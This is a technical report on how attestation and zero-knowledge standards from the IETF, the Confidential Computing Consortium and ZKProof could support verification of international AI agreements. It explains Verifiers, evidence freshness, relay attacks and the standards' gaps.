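# Attestation and Zero-Knowledge Standards Bodies as Infrastructure for AI Verification

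## What does AI verification need from shared standards, and who writes them?

Remote attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are two ways of checking a claim about a computer without taking its owner's word for it. In remote attestation, a device sends signed information about its hardware and software to someone elsewhere, who evaluates it. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Engineers developed both for purposes such as cloud computing, payments and digital identity. AI governance researchers have since proposed using them to let a government or an auditor check how a company, or a rival state, trains and runs its AI models.

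Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs both depend on shared specifications and code, because whoever makes a claim and whoever checks it must agree on what the signed data mean. Three groups produce much of this material. The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry group that hosts open-source software for protected hardware. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on remote attestation. ZKProof is a community of cryptographers and companies that wants to standardize zero-knowledge proofs. None of the three set out to police AI agreements. A verification regime (the rules, institutions and tools that parties to an agreement use to check each other's compliance) would have to adapt their work or develop its own from scratch.

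### Attestation, protected hardware and proofs

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) illustrates remote attestation with a bank whose central system deals only with computers known to be in a good state. As a computer starts up, a protected component measures each piece of software, usually by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software does. The component signs these measurements with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. A service that the bank trusts checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with known-good ones, and the bank then accepts or refuses the transaction. In the IETF's vocabulary, the computer is the Attester, the checking service is the Verifier and the bank is the Relying Party. The paper refers to a good state "for some value of 'good'", since establishing which software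 is running is separate from judging whether that software deserves trust.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what is inside. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment in which unauthorized parties cannot see data in use, change that data or change the code. Unauthorized parties can include the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the machine. Confidential computing means working inside a TEE that can also attest to its own state, so that users can check remotely that the TEE is secure before they send anything to it.

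The consortium's threat model excludes attacks on availability, such as the hardware's owner cutting the power. It also excludes long, invasive physical attacks on a chip, for instance with electron microscopes. The consortium works through an example in which a chip's power use, which the owner can measure, reveals a secret key bit by bit. It aims to make snooping by the owner uneconomic, but concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs and benefits differently. This limits the protection it offers in an agreement between states, where the main adversary is a nation state.

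Fortune (2023) illustrates zero-knowledge proofs with two balls, one red and one blue. A colour-blind woman hides them behind her back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Her friend, who sees colours, tells her whether she swapped them. A friend who was bluffing would guess right half the time, so the chance of *n* correct answers in a row by luck is (1/2)ⁿ, or about one in a million after 20 rounds. The woman is eventually convinced that her friend can tell the balls apart, but she still doesn't know which one is red.

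Practical systems replace the balls with a statement about a computation. A developer could publish a fingerprint of a model and then prove that this model produced a certain output from a certain input, without revealing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Such a proof relies on mathematics and on the correctness of the software that makes and checks it, but doesn't require trust in a chip maker. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, a user of a TEE has to trust at least two parties, the hardware manufacturer and whoever is responsible for the code inside. The drawback of proofs is that producing one takes far more computing than running the program itself.

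### What a regime has to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four subgoals. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. Owners would confidentially declare their large clusters and how they use them. The inspecting party (the state, agency or auditor that wants a claim checked) would then test whether the declarations are accurate and complete. The attestation column in the table below draws mainly on this paper's analysis, and the proofs column follows from the definition of a proof.

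| Subgoal | What the inspecting party must establish | Can attestation help? | Can zero-knowledge proofs help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared training and use of models happened as declared | Yes, through signed records of each job | Yes, if the computation is small enough to prove |
| 1.B | Declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require | Yes, through agreed tests inside a TEE | Yes, if the test is itself a computation of manageable size |
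| 2.A | Declared clusters did no large undeclared work | Only if the chips cannot run without leaving a record | Not alone |
| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | Barely | No |

For the first three subgoals, Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, in which chips sign a record that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model generated a particular text. Under 1.B, a rule might require developers, before they deploy a model widely, to test whether it would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using TEEs for such tests. The inspecting party's test and the developer's model would both be loaded into the protected area, where only code that both sides had approved could run and neither side could see the other's secrets.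 Comparing the tested weights and code with those in deployment would show whether the developer had substituted a tamer model for the test.

Subgoal 2.A is harder because an operator can leave computations unreported. A genuine certificate for one training run is no evidence against a second, uncertified run. Baker and colleagues would close this gap with secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. If that software always logs what the chip does, the operator cannot skip or delete a record. Zero-knowledge proofs have no equivalent, since each one covers only the computation that somebody chose to prove.

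Neither technique can do much about hidden clusters, because a chip in an undeclared building need not report to anyone. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that attest to their location, for example by answering servers around the world, with the delays showing roughly where the chip is. That would help inspectors keep track of chips they already know about, provided nobody extracts a chip's private key and fakes its position. Baker and colleagues also consider chips that block forbidden work wherever they are, but these would have to be tamper-proof, which is a major technical problem. Otherwise, finding hidden clusters depends on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, and inspectors who track chips from the factory to the scrapyard.

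This gap limits what the other three subgoals are worth. A party that wants to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so Baker and colleagues treat a regime as roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal:

P(detection) ≈ min(p₁ₐ, p₁ᵦ, p₂ₐ, p₂ᵦ)

where the subscripts stand for 1.A, 1.B, 2.A and 2.B. Suppose attestation caught 95 per cent of violations under the first three and other methods found only 40 per cent of hidden clusters. The figure for the whole regime would be about 40 per cent. (The formula ignores a cheat who spreads small violations over several subgoals, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.) Better attestation standards are therefore worth most to an agreement that already has some grip on where the chips are.

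Chip security is also a problem. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Standards bodies can do little about this directly, because a better data format doesn't help if an attacker can extract the signing key from the chip. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for missing technology.

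### Five things a standards effort can supply

Within those limits, shared standards would let an inspecting party check AI chips from different makers with a single program. NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and the chip designer Graphcore have all built or announced versions of confidential computing for AI chips, according to Baker and colleagues. According to the working group's charter in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, attestation systems exist for particular domains, but there is no interoperable way to create and process their reports across manufacturers. An inspecting party that faced four makes of chip might therefore need four checking programs, quite possibly supplied by the makers of the chips under inspection. With one public format, it could write the program itself and let the other side read the code.

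How much of a standards body's work a regime could reuse depends on which of five things the body has supplied.

1. A specification is a document precise enough that two teams who never speak to each other can build products that work together. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, for example, define a signed data format in which a device describes its own state and characteristics.
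2. A reference implementation is published code that shows how the specification is meant to work. Other programmers can test their own versions against it, and they find ambiguities in the text that its writers missed.
3. Conformance tests are sets of inputs with known right answers, such as valid tokens that a program must accept and malformed ones that it must reject. Without them, "compliant with the standard" is whatever a vendor decides it is.
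4. Security audits are attempts by outside experts to break the design or the code. A program can pass every conformance test and still leak a key through its power use. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists several sources of assurance for TEEs, among them independent evaluation laboratories, audits of open-source components, certification and the vendor's own statements, and these are plainly not of equal weight.
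5. A maintaining institution receives reports of flaws, publishes fixes and decides when an old version is no longer safe. The work does not run out: Baker and colleagues cite a count by Intel of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related hardware security features.

Specifications and the code that implements them often come from different organizations. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, the IETF publishes specifications but produces no implementations, while the consortium hosts code, some of which implements IETF specifications, and publishes no standards. Rival states may even prefer this separation, because a government that would never run its rival's software can still have its own engineers implement a public specification. A common set of conformance tests would then show whether the two governments'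 programs reach the same verdict on the same data.

### The three bodies and their neighbours

ZKProof is the oldest of these groups. Its first workshop, held in the Boston area on 10 and 11 May 2018 to begin standardizing zero-knowledge proofs, drew more than 70 people from universities and industry, according to ZKProof (2018). The initiative wants different implementations to be secure and to work together, and its charter makes its documents free for anyone to use. So far it has produced largely workshops, talks and reference material. Its main document is a community reference, and ZKProof (2022) describes version 0.3 as an incomplete draft. ZKProof (2026) counts 42 accepted papers at the eighth workshop, in Rome in May 2026, and more than 1,000 community members. However, its website still describes the reference's role in the future tense, as a text that "will serve as a trusted specification".

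The IETF announced its attestation working group, Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (RATS), on 7 March 2019 in *WG Action* (2019). The group standardizes the formats in which devices make claims about themselves and the procedures for conveying those claims to whoever relies on them. The IETF publishes the group's documents as Requests for Comments (RFCs), which vary in standing. The architecture by Birkholz and colleagues supplies a common vocabulary and is informational, meaning it is not on the standards track. The Entity Attestation Token is a Proposed Standard, the first level of that track. The group's current charter excludes formats for appraisal policies, the rules for deciding whether a device's report is acceptable. The parties to an AI agreement would have to write those rules themselves, and much of their bargaining would be over them.

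The Confidential Computing Consortium came last, on 17 October 2019, as a project of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) lists the founding premier members as Alibaba, Arm, Google Cloud, Huawei, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent joined as general members. American and Chinese companies have therefore shared this forum from the start. The consortium aims to speed the adoption of TEEs, and its main output is code. The earliest contributions to it included Intel's development kit for its SGX processors and the Open Enclave kit, which lets programmers write one application for several kinds of TEE. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium (CCC)* lists 11 projects and 3,873 contributors. AI agents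 have since become one of the consortium's strategic pillars, according to its executive director in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

Other organizations do overlapping work. The Trusted Computing Group specifies the Trusted Platform Module, a security component that holds keys and measurements, and DMTF publishes a protocol that the parts inside a server use to authenticate one another. The Open Compute Project publishes designs for data-centre hardware, and in October 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium was exploring closer work with it on attestation, starting with whether the two use the same terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets cryptographic standards for the American government that many others also adopt. ISO and IEC, which issue joint international standards, have national standards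 bodies as members, whereas companies and individual engineers do most of the work in the other groups.

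## How does the IETF architecture turn a measurement into a trust decision?

In RFC 9334, the attestation architecture that the IETF published in January 2023, a Verifier judges whether a device's report about itself is acceptable, and a Relying Party then uses that verdict to decide what to do. The RFC describes the roles, the messages that pass between them and who has to trust whom, but it doesn't define data formats. Later IETF documents define those, and several were still drafts in late 2026.

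Suppose an operator tells an inspecting party that one of its servers runs model M. The server is the Attester and the inspecting party is the Relying Party. The Verifier is a service that the inspecting party trusts and may well run itself. Under a treaty, the two sides would have to agree on who runs it.

### From claims to a verdict

A claim is a piece of asserted information, usually with a name and a value, such as "firmware version: 12". Evidence is a set of claims that the Attester produces about itself and normally signs. Inside the device, an "Attesting Environment" measures a "Target Environment". The device has to isolate the two, because software that can alter its own measurements can pass for any other software.

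The Verifier judges the Evidence using Endorsements, reference values and an appraisal policy. An Endorsement might be a manufacturer's certificate for a public key whose private counterpart exists only inside one chip. The Verifier can then conclude that a report with a matching signature came from that chip, provided nobody copied the key on its way into the hardware. Some manufacturing processes generate the key outside the chip and load it in the factory. According to Birkholz and colleagues, protection at that stage can range from a secure area within the silicon to locked doors and limited access. Anyone who obtains a key at that stage can forge Evidence.

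Reference values are the known-good measurements, and they usually come from the manufacturer too. The appraisal policy contains the rules for comparing them with the Evidence. After applying these rules, the Verifier signs an attestation result, which may be a plain yes or no or a longer set of findings. The Relying Party then applies its own appraisal policy. By default, it treats the Attester as non-compliant, so a server that sends nothing is not trusted.

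With this split, the Relying Party needs to trust only the Verifier, not every chip maker. That is convenient for a bank, but it makes rival states depend heavily on one service. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a Relying Party can first ask the Verifier to attest to its own state, but somebody has to judge that Evidence too. This chain of checks ends only when a party runs a Verifier that it trusts for other reasons, for instance because its own engineers built it.

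### How a server measures itself

A server builds its Evidence in layers as it starts, and each layer measures the next before starting it. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can measure applications. No layer may alter the claims about itself. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the Verifier has to rely on an Endorsement for it.

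To support the claim about model M, the chain needs two more measurements. The kernel measures the serving program, which loads the model and answers users' requests, and the serving program measures the model's weights file. The claim therefore depends on the serving program being trustworthy, because a modified one could load a different model and still report M's digest (the output of the hash function).

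*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) notes that weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes and would take too long to hash at start-up. It proposes that the operator store the weights under authenticated encryption, so that decryption fails if anyone has altered the file. The server would record the resulting digest as Evidence. The draft comes from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary.

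An AI server also contains several devices that can attest separately. Birkholz and colleagues call this a composite device and give the example of a large router with many slots. Each slot produces its own Evidence, and a main slot, the "lead Attester", collects the Evidence and sends it to the Verifier. In an AI server, the main processor could do the same for the graphics processors (GPUs). Spina and colleagues want a report from every GPU, and want the whole server to fail if any one report fails. Otherwise the operator of an eight-GPU server could attest seven GPUs honestly and use the eighth for something else.

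### The Verifier's comparisons

The Verifier first sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. The server adds the nonce to its Evidence, signs the Evidence and sends it back. The Verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key, then checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate for that key. If both signatures are valid, it checks the fields in the Evidence. The values below are invented and shortened.

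| Field | Value in the Evidence | What the Verifier compares it with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 7f3a…c2 | The nonce it sent | Equal |
| Chip identity | 0417 | The operator's list of declared chips | On the list |
| Firmware version | 12 | A minimum of 11 | In range |
| Debugging access | Disabled since start-up | "Disabled since start-up" | Equal |
| Digest of bootloader and kernel | 51e0…9a | Reference value from the system's supplier | Equal |
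| Digest of serving program | c4d8…17 | Reference values for three approved releases | One of the three |
| Digest of model weights | a91b…3e | Reference value registered for M | Equal |
| GPU reports | Eight, each with a nonce derived from 7f3a…c2 | The derived nonce, which it recalculates, and the eight GPUs declared | Consistent |

These rows use all four kinds of comparison that Birkholz and colleagues list: equality with a reference value, a range, membership of a set, and agreement with other claims. The check on the chip's identity is easy to overlook, but it matters because an Endorsement shows only that a chip is genuine, and a manufacturer may have sold a million genuine chips. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The derived nonce in the last row follows a rule in Spina and colleagues'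 draft. It ties the GPU reports to this exchange, so the operator cannot insert a report that a GPU produced on another occasion.

When every row checks out, the Verifier states in a signed result that chip 0417 is genuine, runs approved software and has loaded M. Under its own policy, the inspecting party might accept this result for a day and then ask again.

If the operator fine-tunes M, the last digest changes from a91b…3e to 08f2…d5, but the signature is still valid and every other row still passes. The Verifier reports genuine hardware, approved software and an unknown model. It cannot determine how much the new model differs from M, because a hash function gives an unrelated digest whether one bit has changed or all of them. A copy of M saved at lower numerical precision to cut costs would fail in the same way as a different model. The inspecting party needs a rule for such cases,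 such as asking for an explanation before alleging a violation.

Because each layer measures the next, a mismatch lower down does more damage:

| Check that fails | What the Verifier can still conclude |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The hardware is genuine and the software approved, but the file is not the one registered as M |
| Serving program | The chip, bootloader and kernel are as declared, but the reported model digest is worthless |
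| Bootloader and kernel | The chip is genuine, but no claim about the software above it is reliable |
| Nonce | The chip produced this report at some point, perhaps months ago |
| Signature | Nothing |

### Two routes for the report

The Evidence can reach the Verifier in two ways. In the background-check model, the server sends its Evidence to the inspecting party, which forwards it to the Verifier and gets the result back, much as an employer checks a candidate's references. In the passport model, the server sends its Evidence straight to the Verifier and receives a signed result, which the operator can show to several inspecting parties.

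The choice of model affects secrecy. In the background-check model, Evidence passes through the inspecting party, and it can reveal a lot about a machine, including whether it runs firmware with known weaknesses. An operator worried about espionage would probably prefer the passport model, or encrypt the Evidence so that only the Verifier can read it. Ritz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) recommend such encryption in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture*. However, Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel*, considers the background-check model essential where the Relying Party needs the freshest possible information. The passport model scales better and still works when the inspecting party cannot reach the Verifier.

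The route also determines which formats are most important to standardize. Birkholz and colleagues argue that in the passport model, standardizing the result matters more than standardizing the Evidence, since only the Attester and the Verifier have to agree on the Evidence format. A regime with many inspecting parties and one or two Verifiers could accept a different Evidence format from each chip maker, as long as all the results used the same format.

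### Showing that Evidence is fresh

An old report, made while the device was in an acceptable state, would pass every check except the nonce check. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to establish when a device produced its Evidence.

With timestamps, the server signs the time along with its claims, and the Verifier rejects claims older than a set limit. The Verifier has to trust the clock that supplies the time, but many TEEs have no internal clock, and the external one belongs to the operator.

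Nonces avoid the problem, because the Verifier needs only its own clock. If it sent the nonce at time *n* and reaches its verdict at time *v*, it checks that

v − n < limit

The server must have signed after *n*, since it could not have known the nonce earlier. But the nonce dates only the signature. If the server measured a value at time *m* and signed the Evidence at time *s*, the age of that value is at most

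(v − n) + (s − m)

Each bracket uses a single clock, the Verifier's in one and the server's in the other, so the two clocks need not agree. Suppose the server loaded and measured M nine days ago, and the exchange takes three seconds. With a limit of one hour, the nonce check passes even though the model digest is nine days old. The Verifier can learn the digest's age only by trusting the server's own figure for *s* − *m*. An inspecting party that needs to know the current state should therefore have the server measure the weights again after the nonce arrives, which is slow for a very large file.

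Epoch identifiers suit large fleets because the Verifier doesn't have to track a separate nonce for each machine. A distributor periodically sends the same identifier to every server and Verifier, and each server includes the latest one in its Evidence. The distributor and its network are the weak point. An attacker who can tamper with the identifiers can hold all participants in one epoch indefinitely. Even just delaying them can get a Verifier to accept old Evidence as fresh, and detecting lost or reordered messages does not prevent this. For a few thousand servers under an adversarial inspection, nonces look like the safer choice.

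### The documents that fill in the formats

RATS, the IETF's attestation group, has been writing the formats that the architecture does not define. The table shows their status as of 26 November 2026, according to the IETF's list of the group's documents.

| Document | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity Attestation Token (EAT) | A signed format for claims | Proposed Standard, April 2025 |
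| Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW) | A common envelope for attestation messages | Proposed Standard, July 2026 |
| Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) | A format for Endorsements and reference values | Draft 12, in the working group's last call |
| Attestation Results for Secure Interactions (AR4SI) | Common terms for a Verifier's findings | Draft 11 |
| EAT Attestation Results (EAR) | A token that carries those findings | Draft 6 |
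| Epoch Markers | Formats for epoch identifiers | Draft 9 |
| Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) | Attestation that hides which device is speaking | Expired draft |

The EAT would carry the left half of the example's first table, from the nonce to the digests. An extension for "measured components", in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, covers digests of firmware, of software in memory and of data in a file system. A weights file is data in a file system, so the basic format has room for its digest. It is a separate question whether AI-specific profiles could express more about a model. Chips also don't necessarily produce EATs just because the format is standardized, and Mihalcea notes that Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM each have their own Evidence format. The IETF's *RFC 9999 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (2026) announced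 the new wrapper as a Proposed Standard. The wrapper helps with this variety by labelling the kind of message inside, but a Verifier would still need code to read each maker's format.

CoRIM matters most for the right half of that table. The digest a91b…3e is useful only if the Verifier receives it from someone entitled to say what M is. CoRIM is the format in which a chip maker, a software supplier or a device's owner would send such values. In late November the draft was in last call, the working group's round of comments before a document goes on to wider review. Individual drafts describe how Intel's and Arm's products would use CoRIM, and another working group draft, CoSERV, defines how a Verifier would look up the values it needs.

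AR4SI defines a "trustworthiness vector" for expressing the verdict, and EAR puts the vector into a signed token. The IETF aims to normalize findings so that the Relying Party can write simpler rules. An EAR token also records the context of the appraisal, which an auditor could later use to reconstruct the basis for the verdict. In a dispute over the mismatched digest, that record might be more useful than the verdict. EAR can report on each Attester in a composite device separately, so it could show which of the eight GPUs had failed.

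Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) lets a device show that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. The last version of the DAA draft dates from 2 March 2026 and expired during the working group's last call. This probably matters little for AI verification, because an inspecting party that wants to count chips can't accept fully anonymous reports. It couldn't tell whether two reports came from two chips or one.

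The group's earlier milestones on the IETF charter page had AR4SI and DAA due for submission in December 2023 and CoRIM in March 2024, but none of the three had become an RFC by late November 2026. Implementers are waiting for them. Spina and colleagues, for example, list AR4SI and CoRIM as formats they plan to adopt. Negotiators who started now could rely on a stable format for Evidence, but would have to build on drafts for reference values and results.

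### Binding the report to the right machine

Genuine, fresh Evidence can still come from the wrong server. An operator could keep one honest server running M and serve its customers from another that runs a different model. When the inspecting party sends a nonce to the second server, that server forwards it to the honest one and returns the honest server's Evidence. The Evidence passes every check in the table. Security researchers call this a relay attack.

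Transport Layer Security (TLS), the usual protection for internet connections, shows that the other end holds the key for a certain name, but not what software is running there. The IETF set up a separate working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), to combine TLS with attestation. The IETF's *SEAT* (2025) records an introductory session in Montreal on 4 November 2025.

Ritz and colleagues describe the basic mechanism in a draft that the group has not adopted. Both ends of a connection derive a value unique to that connection. From it they calculate two "binders", one for each end, and the server signs its binder into its Evidence. The inspecting party would then reject the honest server's Evidence on any other connection. The Evidence also has to name the key that authenticates the connection, and that key must stay inside the TEE. Otherwise the second server could get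 the honest one to sign a binder for a connection the honest server never made.

The server can send this Evidence during or after connection setup. Spina and colleagues report that formal analysis has found relay attacks on some designs that send it during setup. Sending it afterwards requires an unbroken encrypted connection from the inspecting party to the TEE. Large services often place a load balancer in front of their servers that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic, which breaks the binding. Spina and colleagues think this constraint affects most real deployments. They recommend load balancers that forward traffic without decrypting it, which they consider acceptable for much AI inference.

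Even a perfect binding covers only the inspecting party's own connection. To learn which model ordinary customers get, the inspector would have to connect as they do, or customers would have to check the Evidence themselves.

SEAT is at an early stage. Its charter, in the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, limits the first protocol to TLS 1.3 and its datagram variant, and calls for formal analysis alongside the drafting. On 24 October 2026 the IETF listed one adopted document, Mihalcea's draft on security goals and use cases. All the protocol proposals were individual submissions. According to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026, 19 of the 26 people who answered a poll had not read the latest version of a leading proposal. Mihalcea's draft lists the governance of AI agents as a use case, in which a governance body checks the Evidence,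 but covers it in only a few lines.

### The rules that the standards leave out

The IETF's RATS charter excludes formats for appraisal policies, both the Verifier's rules for Evidence and the Relying Party's rules for results. The working group can therefore standardize how a server reports firmware version 12 and how a supplier publishes a recommended minimum, but not the rule that a version below that minimum is rejected. Mihalcea's draft also leaves out appraisal policies.

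This is a large gap for a verification regime. Two Verifiers could receive the same Evidence and the same reference values and reach opposite verdicts while complying with every IETF document. One might accept firmware version 11 or later, while the other accepts only version 13. They might also disagree on whether a lower-precision copy of M counts as M, or whether a nine-day-old digest is recent enough. Such differences are harmless in a commercial setting, because a bank and a hospital can reasonably want different rules, but between rival states any of them could lead to an accusation.

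The exclusion covers the format of the rules as well as their content. Even if two governments agreed on every rule, they would have no IETF format for writing the rules down and confirming that both Verifiers applied the same ones. They could instead agree on a single policy file in a format of their choosing and compare its hash. Spina and colleagues similarly recommend including a hash of the Verifier's policy settings in the Evidence, since a Verifier with the wrong settings could sign false passes with full authority. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone able to change the policies, Endorsements or reference values compromises the whole process.

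### Is the measured code any good?

If the server in the example passes every check, the inspecting party knows that it loaded the file on somebody's list, but not whether the file deserved to be there. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice someone makes about that system. Attestation informs the choice, but the Evidence leaves out much of what matters. M's digest doesn't show whether M can help someone design a weapon. An approved serving program may also contain a flaw that lets the operator redirect requests to another model, and discovering the flaw doesn't change the program's digest.

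So the hard work comes before the attestation, when someone reads the code, tests the model and signs the reference values. In ordinary use, the manufacturer typically supplies both the Endorsements and the reference values, so the customer relies on the maker's account of its own product. An inspecting party might accept that for firmware, but it could hardly accept the operator's own account of what M is.

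Birkholz and colleagues also note that physical possession of a device makes some attacks possible, so a Verifier's owner may decide to trust only devices on its own premises. That policy fits inspections badly, because all the devices belong to the party under inspection.

### What happens after launch

Evidence describes an Attester's past state and, in the words of Ritz and colleagues, "makes no representation about the Attester's state at any later time". A server that attests to M at noon can load a different model a minute later, unless the approved software prevents it, and an intruder can alter the kernel of a machine that started up cleanly. Mihalcea would like Relying Parties to have assurance that any later change will follow rules they have accepted, but knows of no current system that provides this. Frequent attestation shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed but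 can't eliminate it, because something can still change between checks.

Spina and colleagues built their framework around frequent attestation. They say most present systems check once at start-up and assume nothing changes. The public review draft, version 0.9.6, dates from May 2026, and the group plans to follow it with a reference implementation. The framework sorts Evidence into three layers: platform (the chip and its firmware), image (the software and model files) and runtime (what the machine does while running). A program inside the TEE would gather runtime Evidence every 60 seconds by default. It would check whether anyone had modified the kernel's tables, which programs had started and which network addresses they had contacted.

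Each layer produces a verdict. If any layer fails, the whole machine is immediately no longer trusted. Unexpected behaviour short of a failure can trigger an alert. The framework recommends tying the verdict to cryptographic keys, so a server that fails loses the keys it needs to decrypt its data. It can then do no useful work, and the operator has to set up a replacement from scratch. A server that stops reporting counts as failed after twice the reporting interval (two minutes by default), so an operator who disabled the reporting software would gain very little time.

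The framework departs from the simplest reading of RFC 9334 by appraising Evidence inside the TEE, or right next to it, and sending out only the signed verdict. Checking a kernel can involve gigabytes of memory, too much to export every minute. Local appraisal also keeps the operator's private data on the machine, which would suit a company that does not want inspectors looking through its memory. But the inspecting party then sees conclusions instead of Evidence, and has to verify that the agreed program produced them. To make bad verdicts harder to suppress, the framework records results in a public, append-only log, which would expose an operator that gave an inspector a different result. States that regard the condition of their AI clusters as secret may not accept a public log.

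Under another rule in the framework, the platform's supplier sets the reference values for the kernel and the monitoring software, and the customer who rents the machine cannot override them. Spina and colleagues intend this to protect against a malicious insider at the customer. In an inspection, the same rule could stop an operator from approving its own modified kernel, provided that someone other than the operator held the supplier's signing key.

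The framework's threat model is less suitable. It leaves physical attacks on chips to the cloud provider's own security, which makes very little sense when the provider is being inspected rather than protecting its customers. The framework also has several acknowledged blind spots. Basic kernel checks miss some ways of redirecting the kernel's functions, and an attacker who stays within the expected pattern of behaviour triggers no alarm.

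For AI, the most serious limitation is that no standard yet exists for evidence about what a GPU is doing, such as its patterns of memory access. The runtime checks cover processes, network connections and system calls, but evidence about GPU activity depends on what each manufacturer chooses to expose. Continuous attestation of this kind would probably detect an operator starting an unapproved program on the server, but it would be much less likely to detect an approved program doing unapproved work on the GPUs.

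## What does the Confidential Computing Consortium supply?

The Confidential Computing Consortium mainly supplies open-source code and written guidance. Chip makers such as Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA design the protected hardware, and most of the protocols that the consortium's projects use come from the IETF or DMTF. The consortium's home page blurs this division by listing "attestation specifications" among the things it maintains. Members can take protocols they want to propose to a standards body. For example, one consortium group wants to tie a program's network identity to attestation, and its work contributes to an IETF draft.

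### Which project does what

The consortium's home page lists 14 projects, and the table shows the eight most relevant to a verification regime. Several of them work with confidential virtual machines, now the most common form of TEE. The hardware protects the memory of a whole simulated computer from the machine that hosts it.

| Possible use in a regime | Project | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Judging Evidence | Veraison | Provides components for building a Verifier |
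| Judging Evidence | Certifier Framework | Combines a library for applications with a server that evaluates policies |
| Running workloads | Gramine | Runs existing Linux programs inside a TEE |
| Running workloads | Enarx | Runs one compiled program unchanged on several makes of TEE |
| Running workloads | Open Enclave | Gives developers a single interface for writing TEE applications |
| Running workloads | dstack | Puts containers (programs packaged with the files they need) into TEEs |
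| Secure services | Coconut SVSM | Provides services such as a virtual Trusted Platform Module inside a confidential machine |
| Device authentication | SPDM-RS | Implements DMTF's device authentication protocol in the Rust language |

On the server that runs model M, dstack could start the serving program inside a confidential virtual machine. Coconut SVSM could keep the measurements where the machine's operating system cannot alter them, the isolation that the IETF architecture calls for. SPDM-RS could help the main processor check that it was communicating with a genuine GPU, and Veraison could evaluate the resulting Evidence. The inspecting party would probably have to assemble and test this combination itself.

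Of the four projects for running workloads, dstack is the only one whose 2026 review mentions AI hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium says dstack added support this year for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and AMD's confidential virtual machines. With Enarx, inspectors could review one program and accept it on both Intel's and AMD's chips.

Gramine's developers first hardened it for Intel's SGX. Intel has announced that its coming Diamond Rapids processors will be the last to support SGX, although security updates will continue into the early 2030s. The developers have extended Gramine to Intel's newer TDX, and they want this version to require users to trust less code than an ordinary confidential virtual machine does.

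None of these projects determines who chooses the firmware inside a confidential machine. At present the cloud provider usually does, and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI has objected that users therefore cannot fully verify what they are trusting. In an inspection, the provider may be the company under suspicion. Nathaniel McCallum of AMD presented a possible remedy to the consortium's technical council in 2026. His Portable Machine Image format lets the customer supply the firmware and produces the same measurement on any compliant host. The usual firmware has 3.6 million lines, but his demonstration used a starter program of about 12,000, which two rival governments could plausibly each read.

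### How Veraison judges Evidence

Veraison is the project closest to what an inspecting party needs. Its premise is that one verification service can hardly suit every deployment, but building each service from scratch is expensive. It therefore offers a common core with a plug-in for each type of attestation. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify the code, so two governments could each build a Verifier from the same published components.

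The documentation for Project Veraison's services describes one path for reference material and another for Evidence. Together they work as follows:

1. A supplier, such as a chip maker, submits a file in the CoRIM format. It contains Endorsements, reference values and trust anchors, which are the keys that Veraison will use to check signatures.
2. The plug-in for that hardware decodes the file, and Veraison stores the contents.
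3. An Attester or a Relying Party requests a challenge and submits Evidence in response.
4. The plug-in extracts the claims from the Evidence and uses them to work out which stored records apply.
5. Veraison retrieves the trust anchor and checks the signature, then compares the claims with the stored values.
6. It returns the verdict as an EAR token.

A regime would have to add the most to step 1. A chip maker is an obvious source of firmware measurements, but the parties would have to decide who may register M's digest and whether one side can do so without the other's consent.

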